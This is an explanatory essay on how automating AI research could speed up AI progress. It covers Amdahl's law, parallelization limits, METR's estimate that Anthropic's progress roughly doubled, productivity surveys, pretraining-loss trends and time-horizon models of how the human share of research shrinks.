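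At the first milestone, the forecast allows for slow steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding gets about 100 times as fast but research overall only five times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and discuss what to do next. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up would still require coding to be 81 percent of the work. They reach that figure by assuming that faster coding can partly substitute for other inputs. A team that codes instantly can use all the company's chips for its most important project without leaving them idle (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times), redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2), and catch bugs before they spoil a run (1.2 to 2). With σ = 0.61 and plenty of AI labour, coding would need to be only about 47 percent of the work, so a fivefold speed-up is plausible if tasks substitute for one another as easily as Tadepalli assumes.

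For the later milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that Amdahl's law limits how fast researchers get through a given list of experiments, but progress also depends on which experiments they choose. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments superbly but doesn't speed up the work of carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two, but if researchers also learned three times as much from the chosen experiments, progress could be six times as fast. Their small survey of researchers at leading companies suggests that the best employees' choice of experiments yields about 3.25 times as much progress as the median employee's.

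This reply is right about what the law covers, and Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out an explosion driven by superhuman choice of research directions. But the reply applies only once AI chooses experiments better than the best people do. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that this is an advanced skill, likely to arrive well after the ability to run experiments. Until then, people choose the experiments, and their time is one of the slow steps. Better experiments also don't help with everything. If nobody can reliably judge whether a model's essays have improved, it's unclear how a laboratory could quickly make them better.

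Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best human researchers, including at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. Even its weakest relevant skill must meet that standard, so no task would remain that only humans can do. Greenblatt compared the situation to pure mathematics. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians ran at 1,000 times human speed, mathematics would surely advance more than 1,000 times as fast, however varied the work. Any remaining limit in AI research would have to come from compute.

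The critic accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrawing the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but remained generally doubtful of such large speed-ups. The critic also suggests that milestones this broad may take longer to reach, since a superhuman AI researcher would have to be close to superhuman at everything. Lifland expects less of a delay. Long coding projects already involve vague goals and results that are hard to check, so AI that masters them should have most of the other skills too.

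In Greenblatt's reply, the slow tasks come before the milestone instead of after it. If AI lacks one necessary skill for years and then acquires it, takeoff starts later but goes faster. The bottleneck would then make takeoff harder, although Amdahl's law is often used to argue for a soft one.

### The penalty for parallel work

A thousand researchers don't make progress a thousand times as fast as one, because some of them try the same ideas and all of them have to keep track of what the others are doing. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size, which is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's law that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

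Economic models usually raise research effort to a power below 1, so adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally. Greenblatt has used 0.7, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and ten times as many make it five times as fast. Tadepalli's ceiling of 367 for 90 percent automation falls to about 62 with an exponent of 0.7 and to about 6 with an exponent of 0.3.

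The lower value may be more accurate for very large teams. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes an exponent of roughly 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With these exponents, the second increase, which is fiftyfold, helps about as much as the first, which is fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly guess that 30 times as many researchers would make progress about three times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32.

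AI that thinks faster avoids most of this penalty, since a quicker researcher has no extra colleagues to coordinate with. *Slow corporations* uses this to argue for large speed-ups, comparing an ordinary AI company, with 4,000 researchers and a year to work, to a slow one with 800 middling researchers, one week, and enough chips to match the ordinary company's total compute. The post's guess is that the ordinary company would match the slow one's progress in a tenth of its year or less. By the same argument, a company with 200,000 AI researchers as good as the world's best, each working 50 times as fast as a person, should have a similar advantage over the ordinary company. The post's best guess is that it would make progress 20 times as fast.

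That conclusion assumes adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, which may be false. The post gives the example of a wheat field that would yield far less with a hundredth of its water but little more with a hundred times as much. It argues that this asymmetry probably matters little for AI research, which has kept advancing while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. The comparison is a useful check on anyone who thinks slower researchers would be a disaster but faster ones would hardly help, though the factor of 20 is still a guess.

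Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no fixed exponent can be right. With any exponent above zero, enough researchers could produce any speed. At 0.7, a laboratory could go 1,000 times as fast by hiring about 19,000 times as many people. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, concludes that at any given time, only a limited number of researchers can usefully work in parallel.

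AI research is limited partly by training runs, where each step of the computation has to wait for the one before, and partly by the need to divide up the work and combine the results. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's logs without any training. But they also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

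Better tools, such as software that lets many agents work as a team, can raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it never slows them down. If it rises more slowly, it could delay an intelligence explosion or prevent one. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast it rises, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

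## How much faster AI progress has become so far

METR judged in an assessment published on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the best evidence so far of how partial automation affects the pace of a real laboratory. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

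### The benchmark index

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post that redraws METR's graph in several ways, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. METR's overall judgement is that progress is "about twice" as fast, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the confidence interval.

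The estimate depends on which models METR counts. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

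The shape of the curve is also disputed. According to dprkay, a single large jump with the model Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points quite well. But METR's data rule out a jump with no acceleration afterwards. The shape matters for extrapolation, because a jump that came from one discovery might not happen again.

The choice of baseline could make the measured speedup too high or too low. Epoch AI found that the best score from any developer began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic has roughly doubled a pace that was already fast for the industry. But METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is Anthropic catching up.

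METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug until the tests pass. This excludes judgments such as whether a research direction is worth another month. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is slower than benchmarks suggest. His main evidence is that the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. METR lists the focus on gradable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, but it also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

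METR published the index, so outsiders can argue about it, but they can't assess most of the reasons behind the overall judgement. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

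The result is more credible because METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research gets harder as it advances and depends on compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also saw a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

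### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute contributed to progress both before and after October 2025. But if a company's compute tripled every year throughout that period, the tripling can't explain why progress sped up.

METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would account for 80 percent of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The same share would give 1.24 times the old pace if progress is now 1.3 times as fast, and 2.6 times if it is 3 times as fast.

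Mythos Preview, an early version of the Mythos model, is the clearest example of gains with another cause. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for its gains and attributed those it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that this is the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly. METR's 80 percent figure can still be right, since it applies to October 2026 and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. But it would be a mistake to credit AI with 80 percent of all Anthropic's gains since October 2025.

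Anthropic's staff told METR that AI has so far sped up research mainly by assisting them. They also reported "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions on its own.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that. If both figures are right, employees' output roughly doubled in a few months.

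METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Employees answered them quickly on Slack, and a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. People can also misjudge their own speed. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much worse tools, so Anthropic's staff may not err in the same direction. But the experiment shows that people who do the work every day can misjudge the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points.

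Anthropic had already used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. By November, METR had concluded that such a speed-up was probably happening.

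Even an accurate report of a speed-up can overstate its value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, discusses this in the note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, where his examples of barely useful code include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Suppose an agent builds such a tool in an hour when a person would have needed twelve. The agent's user can truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up, but would never have spent twelve hours on the tool, and it may be worth only slightly more than the hour it took. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its own estimates of time saved as an upper bound.

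Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed, but estimated median gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Another METR study (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 agent transcripts from seven METR staff. By this estimate, AI cut the time needed for those tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person.

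A company is 12 times as productive in the strict sense only if it values its AI as much as getting 12 hours of work from every employee for each hour on the clock, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies this test to an earlier claim of 4 times. The post describes even that as very unlikely and argues that, if it were true, far more advanced AI should arrive much sooner.

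### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's note uses Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before to estimate how much more research each of them did, rather than relying on people's reports of their own productivity. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly. In the simplest economic model, where the elasticity of substitution σ between code and other work is 1, a researcher's output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

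The answer hardly depends on σ, although σ greatly affected the ceilings in the previous section. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding once it gets fast, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the extra code.

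| σ | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

The note's title refers to the coincidence that Anthropic's figure for the growth in code output is close to e², or about 7.4. When code output grows by a factor M, a small change in σ around 1 shifts the logarithm of the estimate in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e².

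The table can also be used to estimate σ. At σ = 0, an engineer could write at most twice as much code, because their other work would limit them, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17 percent of people's time, which would put σ at 0.5 or above. If that held for research tasks in general, automating 90 percent of them could make research at least 100 times as fast, given enough AI labour, rather than 10 times as fast under Amdahl's law. But this estimate divides work into only two broad categories, coding and everything else, and one narrow task within "everything else" could be much harder to replace.

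The weakest part of this estimate is the eightfold increase in code, which Anthropic itself says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the lower bound on σ falls to about 0.3 if coding is still at most 23 times as fast. Researchers may also write some code because it has become fun. AI probably helps less with the code that matters most, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Allowing for the extra lines as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

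Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. His estimate seems a better guide than the polls, mainly because the eightfold figure records how people spent their time. His estimate is also for the spring, while the poll that gave 12 is from October and concerns a stronger model.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

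Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If a team comes up with experiments twice as fast and has the same amount of compute, it can't run twice as many of the same size. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt for how the two inputs combine:

speed of progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling research labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that the speedup in its progress from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling, even though its researchers might already have been doing more than twice as much work. Kwa's figure of 2.5 times as much research per person would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

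Even if everyone at Anthropic really were 12 times as productive, the formula would give only 3.9 times the progress. The rest of the gap could be explained if AI speeds up only some of the work. If AI made people 12 times as fast at four-fifths of their work and didn't help with the remainder, Amdahl's law implies that they would finish all of it 3.75 times as fast, and progress would be 2.1 times as fast. The four-fifths is an invented figure, and many other combinations would also lead to a doubling, so the match isn't evidence for this one. The example does show that the poll and the benchmarks needn't contradict each other.

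METR's estimate of AI's contribution, about 1.8 times, is close to the 1.7 times that follows from Kwa's estimate. This agreement is mildly reassuring because one method starts from benchmark scores and the other from lines of code. It would be more reassuring if the exponent of 0.55 behind Kwa's figure were better established, since an exponent of 0.4 would give 1.4 times and 0.7 would give 1.9.

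### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

Figures from OpenAI suggest a much larger acceleration. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, the task it learns in pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8.

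*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The ratio is large partly because the old rate was low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes the simple explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used compute that it couldn't put to good use before. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research.

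OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. So AI's contribution to research probably doesn't explain most of the sevenfold change, though OpenAI adds that AI has already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models.

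The measurement may also be unreliable because the held-out sample is small and comes entirely from OpenAI's own code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens tend to be harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the early slope may look too flat and the ratio too large. But a change made in 2024 can't by itself explain a bend in 2026.

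Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. The best models thus improved quickly during the years when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Comparing METR's "twice" with "seven times" therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is accelerating more than Anthropic.

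### Counting discoveries

Benchmarks and loss measure models, but researchers can also count the discoveries that people and models make, using public records that companies can't redact. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Their study, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, is part of METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates. Another note in the series separates human from agent contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

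However, a count of discoveries can change much more abruptly than the pace of research. OpenAI gave its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Then it upgraded one of the models, with a loss of about 0.76, and solutions to long-standing problems began arriving in quick succession. The count of solved problems would have barely risen for a year and then jumped, even though the models improved throughout. Mathematics also needs no experiments on scarce chips, so a burst of proofs is weak evidence that AI research will speed up by as much. New algorithms are more relevant to AI research, but the ones that matter most for training are often secret.

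### From assistance to leadership

In August 2026, people at Anthropic still led about three-quarters of the research, but progress had probably already become much faster. Research can therefore speed up well before AI takes over the last human step. This is some evidence for the gradual acceleration that a soft takeoff would involve.

A doubling in the speed of AI progress is poor evidence about what comes next, because laboratories that show the same doubling today could later progress at very different speeds. Suppose the doubling reflects 3.5 times the research labour, as in Greenblatt's formula, and AI labour is plentiful. AI must then be doing about 71 percent of the tasks if σ is 0, but only about 39 percent if σ is 0.61. Once AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the laboratory where σ is 0 would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as people alone, and the one where σ is 0.61 about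 26 times as fast.

None of these measurements comes from a period when AI chose the research questions. Handing those decisions to AI could slow a laboratory down, even as the human share fell, if AI chose worse than people do. If it chose better, progress could be faster than both calculations suggest, because they include only the amount of work done. METR judges that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so Anthropic's record contains almost no examples of either outcome.

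Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until February. If AI speeds up progress more by leading research than by assisting with it, the index should have climbed faster in the second half of the year since October 2025 than in the first. The data are too sparse to tell, since the interval for the whole period is 1.5 to 2.8 and the period includes only a handful of models. A few more months of data might show whether the pace rises with AI's share of the work.

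## How the human share shrinks as AI improves

A common argument for a soft takeoff is that AI will take over research a few tasks at a time. If research consists of 100 tasks, AI might do five at first while people do the other 95. Later AI does 15 and people do 85. Research speeds up a little with each handover, and machines never replace people all at once.

### The gradual handoff

This argument has four premises. AI gets good at different tasks at different times. People can do whatever AI can't, so a gap in its skills slows the work but doesn't stop it. Each handover of a task to AI saves some time. No single handover is large compared with the whole.

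According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano supports the last premise by arguing that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. That version would already have been useful, so nothing transformative should arrive without precursors. The post illustrates this with British economic output, which follows a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

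Even if all four premises are true, progress might not speed up smoothly, because under Amdahl's law a series of equal handovers of work to AI leads to a late jump in speed. For steady acceleration, each handover would have to be smaller than the one before.

### Why many tasks might go at once

Opponents of the gradual view mostly reject the last premise. Suppose AI can do 40 of the 100 tasks and fails at the other 60 because it doesn't notice when an early mistake has spoiled the later steps. People then have to watch over all 60. A new model that caught its own mistakes could take over all of them in a single release, even though none of them matters much by itself. Even if the remaining tasks didn't depend on a shared skill, a small improvement could be enough for most of them if they were about equally hard.

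*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the extreme version of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from relatively unimpressive to strongly superhuman in a very short time, perhaps a few hours. Nothing that abrupt has happened, though there was a smaller jump when OpenAI produced a burst of mathematics results after a single upgrade.

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave another reason to expect AI to take over many tasks at about the same time. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and workplaces are set up for one person with the full context to do them all. Employers usually need decades to rearrange work around a machine that can do a fifth of it. If AI improves much faster than that, it might take over little of a job until it can do nearly all of it. This is probably less true of AI companies, which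 rearrange work quickly, as the end of office hours on one OpenAI team suggests.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much research tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary a lot, AI automates them gradually, but if most of the remaining tasks are about equally hard, AI automates those at about the same time.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Tadepalli has tried to estimate this spread from METR's measurements of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Tadepalli imagines all research tasks ordered by length and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The share of research that AI can do is then the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

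This method counts hours rather than tasks, and the difference matters. METR timed skilled people on 96 of the tasks it uses to test models, and the 15 tasks that took more than four hours accounted for 74 percent of the total time.

The method also needs to know how common very long tasks are. Tadepalli assumes a *Pareto distribution*, a long-tailed pattern that also fits large fortunes, which gives

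human-only share = constant × (time horizon)^(−k)

The tail index, k, measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli's main estimate is 1.31. With that value, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. At that rate, the human-only share would fall from 50 to 5 percent in about 11 months, or about 2.5 doublings (log₂(10)/1.31). Some of the horizon's growth comes from additional compute, so the fall would take longer if companies stopped adding chips.

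The next table starts from a human-only share of 50 percent. Its last column uses an exponential distribution instead of the Pareto distribution, which makes very long tasks much rarer.

| Months | Doublings of the horizon | k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 35% | 20% | 14% | 25% |
| 9 | 2 | 24% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 13 | 3 | 17% | 3% | 1% | 0.4% |
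| 17 | 4 | 12% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.002% |

A Pareto distribution makes the handoff gradual, because each handover is smaller than the last by the same proportion. With an exponential distribution, the human-only share at first falls more slowly than in the k = 1.31 column, then almost vanishes within two more doublings.

A gradual handoff can still be a hard takeoff. With k at 1.31 and a doubling every 131 days, the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the speed of research doubles every 100 days, so after a year it is about 12 times as high. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the next but the slope is still dangerously steep.

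### How good the estimate is

The value of 1.31 is based on the 15 tasks that took more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks above one hour gives 0.52, and the fall from 50 to 5 percent then takes 2.3 years. A set of real issues from open-source software projects gives 1.87, which shortens the fall to less than eight months. The 1.87 is probably too high, because METR had asked the developers to contribute issues they expected to finish within two hours, which excluded most of the long ones.

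The doubling time is also uncertain, though less so. In METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days, and at that pace the fall would take 16 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same data, puts recent doublings at about three and a half months, which would shorten the fall to nine months. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of companies' compute.

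A larger problem is that METR chose these tasks to test models, so they aren't a sample of the work done at an AI laboratory. None of the tasks with a measured time took people longer than 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. Anthropic has much better data. It sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes, but it published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the data. If Anthropic also published how long those tasks take, outsiders could replace the least reliable number in the calculation.

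Tadepalli uses the method only to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. Using it to estimate the share itself gives an implausible answer. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. On Tadepalli's fitted curve, a 12-hour horizon would mean people are needed for only 18 percent of the work, with a range of 2 to 55 percent across the interval. Yet Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research that month. The mismatch probably arises because real research is harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. Companies also take time to hand over work that AI can do, but that delay probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

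### Half the time, on tidy tasks

A model that succeeds half the time can take over a task only if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to spot. If it makes four independent attempts at a bug fix, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one works, and a test can pick it out. A three-month training run takes too much time and compute to start with only a 50 percent chance of success.

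If AI must be more reliable before it takes over tasks, the handover starts later but needn't be slower. Tadepalli cites a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which AI has the same chance of failing in each hour that a task would take a human. In that model, the tasks AI can complete 90 percent of the time are about 15 percent as long as those it can complete 50 percent of the time. AI would therefore reach 90 percent reliability on a given task about a year after it reached 50 percent, and the human-only share would follow the same curve about a year later.

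This works if the horizons for different levels of reliability grow at the same rate, as METR found in 2025 for 50 and 80 percent. Readers who commented on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80 percent horizon had since returned to its older, slower trend, after OpenAI's o3, while the 50 percent horizon kept climbing. Some suspected measurement noise in the newest scores. If the 80 percent horizon doubles only every seven months, the human share of work that needs that much reliability would take about 18 months to fall from 50 to 5 percent.

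METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. One task, which takes a person about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies while keeping all of its functions working. The goal is clear from the start, and a program can check the result. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. They average 3.2 out of 16, and none scores above 8.

A research project also contains a lot of what Paleka, who writes about AI research, calls "dark matter", meaning work that fits no category of task. Paleka considers time horizons a poor guide to how fast AI research will accelerate, because a laboratory can speed up a lot by pairing people with AI long before AI can complete whole projects. AI's time horizon is presumably shorter for messy work than for tidy work. Tadepalli's estimate of how fast the human-only share shrinks still holds if both horizons double at the same rate,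 but not if messy work needs a kind of training that companies haven't worked out.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR assumes a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. That is usually true, but the assumption is weaker when comparing a task that takes a week with one that takes a year. Rewriting a large program in another programming language takes years of human work but few new ideas, while choosing the next experiment may take an afternoon.

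In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50 percent time horizon of years to decades on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need little originality. Yet he gave full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 a probability of just under 30 percent, even though an AI with that horizon could do practically all research if length measured difficulty. Anthropic also thinks that what AI still lacks is judgement and the ability to choose goals, which have little to do with the length of a task.

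A task's length also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. The 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April could count as one four-year task, or as 800 tasks of little more than a day each. A single four-year task would be far above the time horizon of any model at the time, while the separate fixes would be within the time horizons of several.

### A share that never reaches zero

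In Tadepalli's formula, the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so Tadepalli warns that the model is unsuited to studying full automation. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, instead assumes that the automated share of coding reaches 100 percent on a definite date. Its model uses an S-shaped curve that would level off somewhat above 100 percent. The group considers a curve that levels off at exactly 100 percent unrealistic, because people would then remain better than AI at some important coding tasks forever.

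The choice makes a big difference to whether research could continue with no people at all, but less difference to its speed. Even if people are needed for 0.1 percent of the work, Amdahl's law allows research to go up to 1,000 times as fast, and a shortage of chips would probably limit its speed well before that point.

### From 20 to 100 percent

Davidson had no time horizon data in 2023, so he estimated how much more training it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He measured the gap in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess was a factor of 10,000.

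Dividing this gap by the growth rate of effective compute gives the time needed to cross it. *METR Time Horizons* puts that growth at about ten times a year. If the rate stayed steady, a gap of 10,000 times would take four years to cross and a gap of 10 times would take one. Davidson expected AI to speed up its own development along the way, and he forecast about three years.

He thought the gap could be much smaller, based on a comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees might be unable to do even 20 percent of human tasks, no matter how evolution had trained them. Making a model three times as large usually means training it on about three times as much data, which takes roughly ten times the compute. If AI resembles brains in this respect, the gap could be as small as a factor of ten.

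The comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, with chimpanzees some way below people. Davidson argued for a larger gap mainly because AI's strengths are so uneven. AI can memorise vast amounts of text and never gets tired, so it might do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest. Similarly, people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with machines that couldn't come close to doing everything. The models of 2026 solve open mathematics problems, but people still make most decisions about experiments, which supports Davidson's view over the chimpanzee comparison.

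However, Tadepalli's numbers imply a fairly small gap. The human-only share would fall from 80 to 1 percent in about 21 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would grow about 50-fold in that time, which is much closer to 10 than to 10,000. But Davidson's estimate covers every occupation, while Tadepalli's covers only AI research, and the 50-fold figure depends on METR's tidy tasks.

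In 2023, Davidson expected companies to automate AI research ahead of the wider economy, and they have. He also guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it would be making AI progress 1.3 times as fast on cautious assumptions, or 1.8 times on more aggressive ones. METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast by October 2026. Nobody has measured whether AI can yet do 20 percent of those tasks, so this acceleration may have come on schedule or early.

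### Constant pressure on one job

Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that AI companies are really trying to automate only one job, their own, and that other work interests them mainly as a source of money. They look for every gain in automating AI research as soon as it becomes possible, so few easy gains should build up, and the human share should shrink fairly steadily. But companies would neglect jobs like teaching or writing novels for a year or two while they worked on research, then automate them quickly with much more capable AI.

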